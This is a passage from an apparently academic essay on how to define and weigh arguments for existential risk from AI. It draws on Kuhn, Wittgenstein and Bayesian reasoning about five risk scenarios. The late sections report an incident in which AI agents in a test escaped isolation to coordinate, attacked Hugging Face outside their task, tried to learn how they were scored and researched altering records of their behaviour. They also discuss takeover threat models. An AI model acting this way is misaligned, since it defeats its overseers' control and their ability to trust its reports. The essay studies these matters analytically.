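Researchers can interpret the same results differently. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disputes about AI to two assumptions researchers rarely state. Realists take intelligence to be a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists take it to be many capacities, each suited to a particular kind of system and its surroundings.

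A formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter illustrates the realist view. It defines the intelligence of a system $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the system does in environment $\mu$ and $w_\mu$ is the weight of that environment. Pluralists object to the adding up. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works well in an empty desert and badly in a forest. Suppose they score 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, while an animal that steers by landmarks scores 0.3 and 0.8. The ants come out as more intelligent if the desert has more than about 54% of the weight. A pluralist would say that no fact about intelligence fixes that number.

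Oldenburg and colleagues argue that the two views work like competing paradigms. When larger models do better on many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better statistical pattern-matching on tests that people happened to choose. Realists therefore worry most about superintelligence and look for a general solution to alignment. Pluralists expect a variety of threats, each needing its own remedy.

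Their leading example is flawed. They contrast a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues, who saw an early form of general intelligence in GPT-4, with a critique by Melanie Mitchell. But Mitchell's paper dates from 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out, so she and Bubeck's team can't have been interpreting the same results.

The dispute over abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models is a better example. Critics replied that pass-or-fail scoring can create the jump. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from about 3% to 35%. Researchers who disagree about what intelligence is can still test this explanation by marking the steps separately. So this disagreement, which looks like a clash of paradigms, is partly an empirical question. It is harder to see what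 test would settle whether a model that gives the right sum is really doing arithmetic.

Oldenburg and colleagues describe a spectrum with intermediate positions. They support it with examples from the literature rather than a survey, so they can't say how common each view is. Pluralism doesn't rule out existential risk. A terrorist who wants a pathogen needs a system that is good at biology, and how that system compares with an octopus doesn't matter. If realists and pluralists can both be proponents, then proponents do not all share a model of intelligence.

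### The three tests, and whether agreement is enough

A disciplinary matrix groups people by profession, so it is a poor guide to who is a proponent. It includes a researcher who studies reward hacking but thinks the existential risk is negligible, and it leaves out a nuclear strategist who thinks AI will probably end civilisation.

Kuhn's account explains why safety researchers carry on when an argument for danger weakens. Refuting the idea of a sudden jump in capability doesn't solve any of their puzzles, so they still have plenty to do. The account also suggests that really moving from research on single-system takeover to research on deliberate misuse is harder than it looks, because the researcher has to learn other exemplars. Kuhn thought that a scientist could be fully persuaded of a new theory and still work with it like a foreigner.

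Kuhn's account gives only limited help in deciding which results are evidence for which claims. Members of a community judge results by whether they solve its puzzles, so a result about reward hacking has no obvious bearing on war, which is a reason not to pool evidence across the five scenarios. But the account doesn't settle whether the members judge well. Astrologers could share generalisations, models, values and exemplars, so sharing a disciplinary matrix doesn't show that a community has good grounds for what it agrees on.

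Critics made a similar charge against Kuhn's account of how scientists choose between theories, which one of them called "mob psychology". Kuhn replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that scientists choose for good reasons. They want a theory to be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful in new findings. These reasons guide the choice but don't determine it, because each is imprecise and they can conflict. Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the accepted explanation of why stones fall. It was simpler because it needed one circle per planet where Ptolemy's needed two, but calculating a planet's position with it took no less work.

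The philosopher Samir Okasha made the difficulty worse by using a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can always combine the rankings given by different criteria into one. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two criteria rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so a majority vote among the criteria gives no consistent ranking. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* responds by appealing to the subjective elements that Kuhn had already allowed for.

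Other critics worry less about how to combine the criteria than about why anyone should trust them. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* points out that calling the criteria "values" suggests that people are free to choose others. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, thinks Kuhn gave them no grounding and that they need to be reliable ways of finding the truth. Kuhn could not accept this solution as it stands, because he doubted that it makes sense to say successive theories get closer to what is really there. But he insisted that later theories solve puzzles better, and he thought an outsider could confirm this from the record, above all from the accuracy of the theories' predictions.

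That record is short for the five scenarios. Kuhn called accuracy the most nearly decisive of his criteria, but proponents can apply it least because they have few predictions to check. They have to rely more on consistency, scope and simplicity, and Kuhn expected reasonable people to differ about those. He also asked what better criterion there could be than the decision of the scientific group. That is a fair question in chemistry, because chemists' predictions have come true so often. AI risk researchers don't yet have a similar record to support their agreement.

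## Family resemblance and definition by a common aim

Lakatos, Laudan and Kuhn disagreed about what the members of a field have in common, but all three expected them to share something, whether a core, a set of commitments or a training. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, questioned that expectation. He observed that people use one word for many things and then assume the things must share some feature that justifies the word.

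Wittgenstein argued against this assumption in sections 65 to 71 of *Philosophical Investigations*, published two years after his death. An imaginary critic complains that he has described all sorts of uses of language without saying what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this and replies that no one feature makes us call them all "language", but that they are related to one another in many different ways.

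### The argument from games

Wittgenstein's main example is games. He tells readers not to insist that games must have something in common, but to "look and see whether there is anything common to all". Some games have no winner, such as when a child throws a ball at a wall and catches it, and the card game patience has no opponent. Skill at chess is quite different from skill at tennis, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes almost no skill. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is also easier to describe as amusing than a world chess final is.

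Each feature is common to some games and missing from others. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance, because build, eye colour, gait and temperament overlap in the same way among relatives. He also compared it to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if none runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein denied only that a common feature explains our use of the word "game". All games are activities, but so are cooking and burglary, so that can't be why we call something a game. He also anticipated the reply that every game has the feature of being a board game, or a card game, or a ball game, and so on. He thought this was just playing with words, like saying that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of the fibres.

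We teach someone the word "game" by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are called "games". The word has no exact boundary because nobody has drawn one, though anyone can draw one for a special purpose. People can use the word without a boundary, just as they could measure a field in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 cm, or can tell someone in a city square to "stand roughly there".

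### Vagueness, ambiguity and lists

Wittgenstein discussed blurred edges and family resemblance together, but they are different. "Tall" is vague, yet everyone it describes has the same feature, height, to a sufficient degree. A family resemblance term can be exact. The American psychiatric manual lists nine symptoms of borderline personality disorder, and a patient needs any five of them for the diagnosis. No symptom is common to all patients, and two patients may share only one.

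An ambiguous word such as "bank" has separate meanings, so it would be odd to count a town's savings banks and river banks together. But people naturally call chess and tag two games, and takeover and war two existential risks from AI, so the phrase "existential risk from AI" doesn't seem to be ambiguous.

A bare list gives no guidance about new cases. "A sardine, a Tuesday or a waltz" doesn't suggest a fourth item, but someone who knows a few games can usually recognise another. The wiki of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, includes a scenario outside the usual five, in which AI makes competition more intense and the behaviour that survives best produces results that none of the competitors want. Like drift towards easy-to-measure goals, this scenario doesn't require a machine to grab power, and like AI-worsened war, it involves rivals harming each other. These similarities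 are a reason to group it with the five.

Science as a whole has already been described this way. Educators agree that students should learn about the nature of science as well as its content, but they disagree about what that nature is. Irzık and Nola (2011), in *A family resemblance approach to the nature of science for science education*, proposed describing it by family resemblance. Observing things and drawing conclusions can't define science, because plumbers do both too. Experiments can't define it either, because astronomers can't experiment on stars as chemists do on chemicals. The approach has been popular, and Irzık and Nola (2023), in *Revisiting the foundations of the family resemblance approach to nature of science*, mention its use in analysing textbooks and training teachers. It can help a teacher explain why chemistry and astronomy are both sciences, but it doesn't make a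 successful chemistry experiment evidence for a theory about stars.

### How much the scenarios overlap

This table gives a rough measure of resemblance between the five risk scenarios by showing how many of the six premises compared earlier are necessary for both scenarios in each pair. Qualified entries, such as "usually necessary", count as necessary.

| | Influence-seeking AIs | Drift towards easy-to-measure goals | AI-worsened war | Deliberate misuse |
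|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system takeover | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Influence-seeking AIs | – | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Drift towards easy-to-measure goals | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| AI-worsened war | – | – | – | 1 |

Single-system takeover, influence-seeking AIs and drift form a close group because each requires powerful AI and conflicting goals. AI-worsened war shares no necessary premise with any of them. It is linked to them only through deliberate misuse, which requires hostile humans, as war does, and usually requires powerful AI, as the other three do. Replacing the machine's hostile goals in a takeover with a terrorist's gives a case of misuse. If the powerful AI is then replaced with a faulty warning system, and the terrorist with two frightened governments, the result is war.

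That link is fragile. If a modest AI could give a dangerous group the last bit of help it needs, misuse doesn't strictly require powerful AI, and the family splits into two parts with no necessary premise in common. An overview of AI misuse by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, draws the same division, defining misuse risks as existential risks that arise from human decisions rather than from autonomous AI. Drift could also separate from the family, since it requires powerful AI and conflicting goals only in a weak sense.

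The exact numbers mean little because they depend on how the premises are divided. Splitting "AI systems have goals that conflict with ours" into two premises, that AI systems have goals and that the goals conflict with ours, would turn every 2 in the table into a 3. The zeros are more reliable, because splitting a premise can't create an overlap where there was none.

If we also counted premises that only make a scenario more likely, all five scenarios would share powerful AI, competition, and the premise that nobody stops the disaster in time. But none of these is specific to the five scenarios. Powerful AI may also help to cure diseases, competition also makes ordinary product failures more likely, and the last premise is true of every disaster. Just as the fact that all games are activities doesn't explain why we call them games, these shared premises don't explain why the five scenarios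 share a name.

### A common outcome

The scenarios share a name because of how they are supposed to end, with humanity extinct or permanently worse off on an enormous scale. Similarly, arsenic, carbon monoxide and snake venom have little in common chemically and harm the body by different mechanisms, but we call them all poisons because of what they do to us. "AI existential risk" can likewise be defined by the outcome, even if the arguments for expecting that outcome are related only by family resemblance.

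Proponents don't fully agree on the outcome either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes writers on AI for using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposes that existential risk should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* discusses the views of Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who also prefers to restrict the term to extinction, because people can agree on what extinction is much more easily than on which other futures are equally bad. He would call the other large dangers "societal-scale risks". The post adds that even extinction has unclear cases, such as a world where all humans have replaced themselves with digital copies of their minds.

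This narrower definition would exclude drift that doesn't end in extinction, and any scenario with influence-seeking AIs in which people survive without power. Wittgenstein would let Critch draw this line for his own purpose. But Wittgenstein thought that drawing a sharp boundary around a blurred concept produces a related concept, not the same one, so Critch's definition can't show that everyone else meant extinction.

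### Harm that accumulates

The hardest case for a definition by outcome is accumulative risk, in which society becomes so fragile that one shock brings it down. Vredenburgh compared this risk to a financial crisis. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the collapse could be permanent. She contrasts her view with that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event".

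Her example takes place in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets. Riots break out among people who no longer trust the news, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

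This story clearly belongs with the five scenarios if membership depends on resemblance. Its slow loss of control over institutions resembles drift, and its ending resembles war, so it would connect those two without going through deliberate misuse. Its place is uncertain if membership depends on outcome. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to last, since economies recovered from the pandemic.

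Kasirzadeh allows a weaker reading of her hypothesis, in which the accumulating risks are catastrophic but not existential. A reader who expects people to rebuild within a century could accept every step of the 2040 story and still choose the weaker reading. This reader's doubt is partly about the facts and partly about how long a loss must last to count as permanent. The question about permanence reflects ordinary vagueness about one feature, the size and duration of the loss, while family resemblance describes the variety in how the scenarios come about.

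### An aim that unites a field

A common aim could also unify a field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would agree with this definition but don't act on it, since these researchers often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

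Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They want one that explains why typical research programmes in AI safety belong to one field and that helps to reduce the harm AI does. They argue that restricting the field to catastrophes from future systems would serve both purposes badly.

On the first purpose, they argue that most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and that the methods are the same whatever the size of the harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A definition that covered only the bomb-making instructions would hide this shared cause. On the second purpose, they argue that the restriction would push aside useful projects, keep some experts out of policy discussions and encourage gatekeeping. Two teams might run the same experiment, but only the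 team that already worried about catastrophe would describe it as relevant to future systems, so only that team's paper would count as AI safety. Companies could also advertise their concern about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation.

The point about shared methods is convincing. The argument about reducing harm depends heavily on the purpose that Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose. A community that correctly ranks projects by how much AI harm they will prevent will prevent more of it than one that ignores some of those projects. But someone who wanted above all to prevent extinction could make the same argument for that purpose and arrive at the restriction that Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject. They answer that work on catastrophes would still get priority in their broader field if it deserved it. They suspect that it doesn't, but proponents of the restriction dispute this.

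Critch would let "safety" cover things like self-driving cars and use "existential safety" for humanity's survival. He recalls that people who worried about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism when extinction was hard to discuss openly, which led to odd remarks, such as that navigation for self-driving cars isn't really AI safety. Both kinds of safety involve avoiding a bad outcome, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, the systems' combined effects could still destroy humanity, much as drivers who would all prefer clean air pollute it together.

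Even if a common aim unites research, it doesn't make the arguments behind that research support one another. An electrician who checks wiring and a detective who hunts arsonists both aim to prevent house fires, but if the detective finds that arson is rare, the electrician has learned nothing about the wiring. Two people can both want to prevent an AI catastrophe while one argues that a single system will dominate and the other that none will. Their shared aim doesn't make either argument more likely to be right.

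A common aim does give arguments a practical connection. Faulty wiring and arson are both reasons to buy a smoke alarm, although better fuses would help only with the wiring. Kasirzadeh recommends different precautions for her two kinds of risk. For sudden disasters caused by a superintelligence, she wants central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, and for accumulating harm she wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find. Someone who supports one plan could accept the aim of the other and still think the money should go elsewhere.

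### Objections to resemblance

Critics of family resemblance often object that anything resembles anything else in some respect. War, like chess, has opposing sides, tactics and a loser, but it isn't a game. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. If such similarities were enough, climate change would count as an AI risk.

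Wittgenstein could answer that the way people use a word sets limits on it, even if no definition states them. If you ask someone to teach the children a game and he teaches them to gamble with dice, you can fairly say that you didn't mean that sort of game, even if you hadn't thought about dice when you asked. This answer works less well for "AI existential risk" than for a word that people use and correct every day, because the people who use the phrase disagree about its limits.

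A better answer is to choose the relevant features in advance and say what they are for. The choice then depends on a purpose but is no longer arbitrary. For example, someone who wants to know which scenarios must be accepted or rejected together should compare their necessary premises and ignore similarities of mood or pace.

One can also take the word "family" literally. The philosopher Hans Sluga has observed that Wittgenstein's phrase mixes kinship with similarity. Kinship depends on descent, however much or little people look alike. On this reading, arguments belong together if they descend from a common source. Kasirzadeh traces worries about dangerous machines from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, to Yudkowsky's informal writings and Bostrom's more systematic ones. Christiano's two scenarios also belong to this line, because he offered them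 as alternatives to the familiar picture of a sudden takeover.

Defining the field by common descent excludes climate change, but it fits research on war and misuse poorly. Scholars were studying false missile alarms and home-made pathogens before they had any reason to worry about AI, so this research is at best connected to the field by later links, not by shared origins. This criterion also includes the field's opponents, because a rebuttal of Bostrom derives from his work as much as a defence does.

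The more serious objection is that resemblance is not evidence, though Wittgenstein has a good defence, since he was explaining how words work and not how to support a theory. Dolphins look like sharks, but their skeletons are bone rather than cartilage because they descend from land mammals. Ancestry is therefore a better guide than looks. It can also show when agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If two scribes copied the same manuscript, their matching texts don't confirm each other, and neither do two arguments with a premise from the same book. But a later argument may not use every premise of the one it came from, and only the premises it still uses can strengthen or weaken it. The influence-seeking AI scenario, for example, no longer includes the sudden jump in capability.

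### The three tests

Resemblance alone can't separate proponents from opponents, because a sceptic's argument may share most of its premises with a proponent's. Their conclusions separate them better. An argument belongs if it concludes that AI is likely enough to cause a permanent loss on this scale for people to act now. That conclusion was too thin to be a hard core, because it gave researchers nothing to work on, but a label only has to sort the cases. Accumulative harm remains a borderline case, and a funder who needs a sharp rule can draw one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's aim doesn't separate the two sides, since many people who dismiss existential risk also want to reduce the harm AI does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would hardly mind, because they want those people in the field.

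Wittgenstein also described a case much like that of a proponent who changes arguments. In section 79, he says that by "Moses" people might mean the man who led the Israelites through the wilderness, or the child whom Pharaoh's daughter found in the Nile. A speaker has "a whole series of props in readiness", so if one description proves false, he can rely on another. Likewise, a proponent who gives up on a sudden takeover can turn to deliberate misuse and still mean the same thing by "existential risk". Wittgenstein asks how much would have to prove false before the speaker gave up his claim about Moses, and suggests that he may never have decided. A proponent may not have decided how many of her arguments would have to fail, either. A common aim doesn't settle this, because she can keep the aim whichever arguments fail.

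Defining the field by family resemblance or by a common aim does not provide a rule for weighing evidence. Knowing which premises the scenarios share is more useful for this, because evidence against a premise counts most against the scenarios that depend on it.

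## Counting evidence when each programme is judged separately

Even when we know which premises a scenario needs, rival scenarios may explain the same observation equally well. An observation should therefore count as support for a programme only if it is more likely under that programme than under its rivals.

Doctors reason this way. Tuberculosis makes people cough, but so does a cold, so a cough alone gives a doctor little reason to prefer one diagnosis to the other. Coughing up blood is much commoner in tuberculosis, so it does count. Bayes's theorem makes this exact. For two rival hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

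$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If it equals 1, even dramatic evidence doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses.

The rivals of a risk scenario include the other scenarios and the view that AI will cause ordinary trouble but no catastrophe, which proponents easily forget. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, someone who expects AI systems to develop hostile goals can explain it, but so can anyone who has used faulty software. Lakatos likewise gave no credit for predictions that common sense already made. The rule of giving no credit for what rivals also predict doesn't require a hard core, and it works for any body of theory that makes predictions.

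### Two ways to miscount

Suppose a faulty AI warning system brings two nuclear powers within minutes of war. Only the people who study AI and war predicted anything like this, so it would be a mistake to credit every AI risk scenario with the success. Someone who has spent years predicting a machine takeover may feel vindicated, having always said that AI was dangerous, but a theory about AI systems with hostile goals gave nobody an extra reason to expect a false alarm from a system with no goals.

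The opposite mistake is to dismiss every scenario because one of them looks implausible. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) describes it in *ASI existential risk*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task. He argues that many people reject existential risk altogether because they find it hard to believe that a technology could escape human control. In his view, the danger comes from the power that a superintelligence would give whoever wields it, human or machine. A doomsday cult could cause a catastrophe by asking an obedient system for a lethal virus. Aum Shinrikyo had programmes for several kinds of weapon and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium, but its attempt to use anthrax failed. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

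Nielsen's evidence that people make this mistake is anecdotal. He mentions conversations, and the psychologist Steven Pinker's irritation at the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips, but he has no figures for how many sceptics reason this way. A sceptic may also legitimately reject several scenarios for separate reasons. Nielsen describes an acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely that any cheap, simple technology could end humanity. That is a direct objection to the deliberate misuse scenario, and it doesn't depend on any view about rogue machines.

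Writing down which argument supports which scenario, as AI Impacts does on its wiki, helps to prevent both mistakes. AI Impacts pairs the scenario in which malign AI agents control the future with the argument that some advanced systems will probably have goals, and that those goals will probably be bad for us. It pairs the scenario in which AI empowers bad people with an argument about labour. Terrorist groups can now recruit only the tiny fraction of talented people who share their aims, but they would no longer have this limit if money could buy intellectual work for any purpose. AI Impacts considers the first argument suggestive but not watertight, and thinks the second raises the risk, though not massively. The second argument would still hold if someone proved that AI systems will never have goals of their own, but the first would fail.

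The wiki lists some evidence separately because it doesn't point to any particular scenario. In a large survey, for example, the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5–10% chance of causing extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Such evidence can raise the estimate of total risk without favouring any scenario. But adding it to the arguments for particular scenarios may count those arguments twice, since the researchers may have based their estimates on them. One general counterargument is that human extinction is a very rare kind of event, so predicting it in any scenario requires strong evidence.

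### An example with invented numbers

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose the five scenarios are mutually exclusive, with probabilities of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3%. That makes 18% in total and leaves 82% for no catastrophe. Then some evidence turns up that is five times less likely under single-system takeover than under every alternative. The new probability of takeover is

$$\frac{0.04\times 0.2}{0.04\times 0.2+0.96}=\frac{0.008}{0.968}\approx 0.8\%$$

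The table compares this case with one in which the evidence is half as likely under all five scenarios as under no catastrophe.

| Outcome | Before | After evidence against takeover only | After evidence against all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system takeover | 4% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Influence-seeking AIs | 4% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Drift towards easy-to-measure goals | 4% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| AI-worsened war | 3% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
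| Deliberate misuse | 3% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Any of the five | 18% | 15.3% | 9.9% |
| No catastrophe | 82% | 84.7% | 90.1% |

Reducing the estimate for one scenario by a factor of five lowers the total by less than three percentage points. A critic who wrongly applied the same factor to all the scenarios would get a total of about 4.2%, less than a third of the correct figure.

In the first case, the probabilities of the other four scenarios rise slightly, but only because all the probabilities have to add up to 100%. The probability of no catastrophe rises by the same proportion. None of the four scenarios yielded a prediction, so a researcher who studies misuse has no reason to count the rise as a success.

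Crediting several scenarios with evidence that supports only one distorts the total even more. Suppose the evidence is five times as likely under deliberate misuse as under any alternative. Misuse then rises from 3% to about 13.4% and the total rises to 26.8%, while each of the other four scenarios falls a little. Crediting all five would give a total of 52.3%.

### When scenarios overlap or share causes

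Real scenarios can overlap. A terrorist group might release an AI system that then seizes power for itself, which would be both misuse and takeover. If the 4% for takeover and the 3% for misuse both include the same percentage point for such cases, the two together come to 6%, and the overall total is 17%.

When scenarios overlap, evidence against one can lower the probability of another. The same evidence against takeover now lowers the probability of catastrophe from misuse from 3% to about 2.3%, because some of the ways misuse could end in catastrophe involve a takeover. The evidence has no bearing on misuse that doesn't, such as by terrorists who only want a pathogen.

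Shared causes matter more. Suppose there is an even chance that competition between AI developers stays intense. The total risk is 30% if it does and 6% if it eases, which averages out at 18%. Then evidence arrives that is four times as likely if competition is easing. The chance of intense competition falls to 20%, and the total risk falls to

$$0.2\times 30\%+0.8\times 6\%=10.8\%$$

Here one observation rightly lowers the whole total, because competition makes every scenario more likely.

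Nielsen proposes a shared cause of this kind. He borrows Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" and asks whether any cheap, easily made technology could kill nearly everyone. He treats a rogue takeover as one instance of the problem. If scientists showed that no such technology is possible, deliberate misuse would become much less likely, as would a takeover that relied on such a technology. Drift towards easy-to-measure goals would be unaffected because it needs no weapon.

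### The chance of a route and the record of a programme

These calculations concern how likely a catastrophe is by a given route, not how well a programme has predicted events. If the nuclear powers agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, a war worsened by AI would become less likely, but the theory behind the warning would not have failed. The warning might even have led the governments to act. If those powers began an arms race, the danger would rise even if the people who study it had not predicted the race.

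Lakatos judges a programme by whether it is progressive, meaning that it predicts new facts and some of those predictions are confirmed. Anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe has to consider everything relevant, including old facts, changes of policy and luck. A programme might therefore be excellent at predicting how AI systems cheat on tests while its members badly overestimate the chance that such systems could defeat humanity.

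One of Nielsen's predictions shows how hard it can be to build a track record. He expects AI to bring large benefits in the near future and institutions to solve many problems as they arise, so people who worry about existential risk will mostly keep seeming wrong. Because he and the sceptics both expect good years, a run of them would neither refute nor support his view.

Separating the routes also helps with judging precautions, because a precaution that closes one route may open another. Nielsen thinks that work on making chatbots better behaved also made them more attractive products and sped up the race to superintelligence, which would bring dangerous knowledge. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied that if a single system is going to dominate the world anyway, people should aim to make it share our goals. Part of their disagreement is about which scenario to plan for.

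### Three findings

Nobody has agreed figures for how likely each scenario made a real finding, so the verdicts in this table give only a direction.

| Scenario | OpenAI agents attack a company | Epoch's capabilities index | Trial of AI help for laboratory novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system takeover | Supports the premise about conflicting goals, silent on the rest | Weakens slightly, disputed | Silent |
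| Influence-seeking AIs | Supports, strength disputed | Silent | Silent |
| Drift towards easy-to-measure goals | Supports weakly | Silent | Silent |
| AI-worsened war | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Deliberate misuse | Supports only the premise about capability | Silent on laboratory skills | Weakens one version slightly, disputed |

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Two people from the research group METR and one from Redwood Research investigated what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face,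 a company that hosts AI models and data, although their reasoning showed they recognised this was outside their task. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

Someone who thinks of AI as a tool that only does what people ask had little reason to expect this incident, so it supports the premise that AI systems can pursue goals that conflict with their developers' wishes. Takeover, influence-seeking AIs and drift all depend on some form of that premise. The incident therefore supports all three, but it should count as only one success.

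Supporters of the influence-seeking scenario have the best case for claiming more evidence. The agents gained access they were not supposed to have, organised joint projects and researched ways to alter the records of their own behaviour. All of this is more likely from systems that learned to acquire influence during training. But one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a simpler explanation under a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence. The agents may just have been trying very hard to complete the task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

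The two explanations predict different behaviour once more access no longer improves such agents' scores. Agents that only wanted to pass should lose interest, while agents that had learned to seek influence for its own sake should hold on to what they had gained. The incident doesn't settle this, because activity died down after many of the agents' runs had ended. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that benefited the group, but that doesn't help much either, because some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose.

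METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Before METR published its findings, The Decoder reported that METR thought a thorough investigation would require researchers to be able to run the same models in similar situations, and ideally to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Experiments like these could distinguish between the two explanations.

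The incident gives weaker support to the scenario of drift towards easy-to-measure goals. The agents certainly pursued the score at the expense of the skill it was meant to measure, but engineers already knew, whatever their views on AI risk, that AI systems exploit flawed measures. The scenario also requires a society that hands its institutions over to such systems, and the incident provides no evidence about that.

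Hundreds of agents running on several different models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, although news reports such as Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) called the AI rogue, a word many readers associate with a single machine seizing power. One agent acted as an organiser, and METR estimates that it gave out about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. A proponent of the single-system takeover hypothesis could argue that agents which coordinate this well amount to one system. But that hypothesis also requires a sudden jump in capability, and nothing in the incident suggests one.

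Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is not a case of deliberate misuse. But it shows that current systems have hacking skills a criminal might want, which supports the premise about capability. It is not evidence about war, though an unplanned attack on a military network would be. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot", which is fair if the warning is about what highly capable agents will do to pass a test.

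### The capabilities index and sudden jumps

Evidence about sudden jumps in capability bears mainly on single-system takeover. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Since the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) came out in September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

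Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves by how well each predicts later results from earlier ones. The curves range from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a particular date. On three of the four measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. The fourth measure, on which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, showed no acceleration.

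The jump from older models to reasoning models was small compared with what a takeover requires. In September 2024 the reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6, and the best older-style model scored 132.7. At 6 points a year, that gap of about 4 points equals about eight months of progress. People had time to notice the jump, and o1-mini did not come close to dominating anything.

The steady trend is only weak evidence against takeover, because many people who expect a sudden jump think it will come when AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and they would expect steady progress until then. If the trend is, say, 80% as likely under takeover as under the alternatives, the probability of takeover in the earlier example falls from 4% to about 3.2%. Gradual progress fits the influence-seeking AI and drift scenarios, but it fits a future without catastrophe just as well, so it doesn't support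 either scenario.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above an extrapolation of the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A line starting at o1-mini's score and rising 14 points a year would have reached only about 167 by then, so the new model is roughly half a year ahead. This may be the start of a faster trend or just one unusually good model, and we can't tell which from a single score.

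AI research itself is a better place to look for signs of an approaching jump. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports, from the company's own measurements, that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI adds that people are still central to the work. Those who expect a jump can point to how fast these figures are rising, but people who expect AI to take over office work gradually would also have predicted a rise. It would be stronger evidence for a jump if the index sped up further each time AI took on more of the research.

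The index is also limited as evidence for both sides. It measures performance on tests, and nobody knows what score would mean a system had enough power to threaten a government. The index could rise at a constant rate while the world changed suddenly, if some ability became useful only above a threshold. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They show little about persuasion or laboratory work.

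### The trial with laboratory novices

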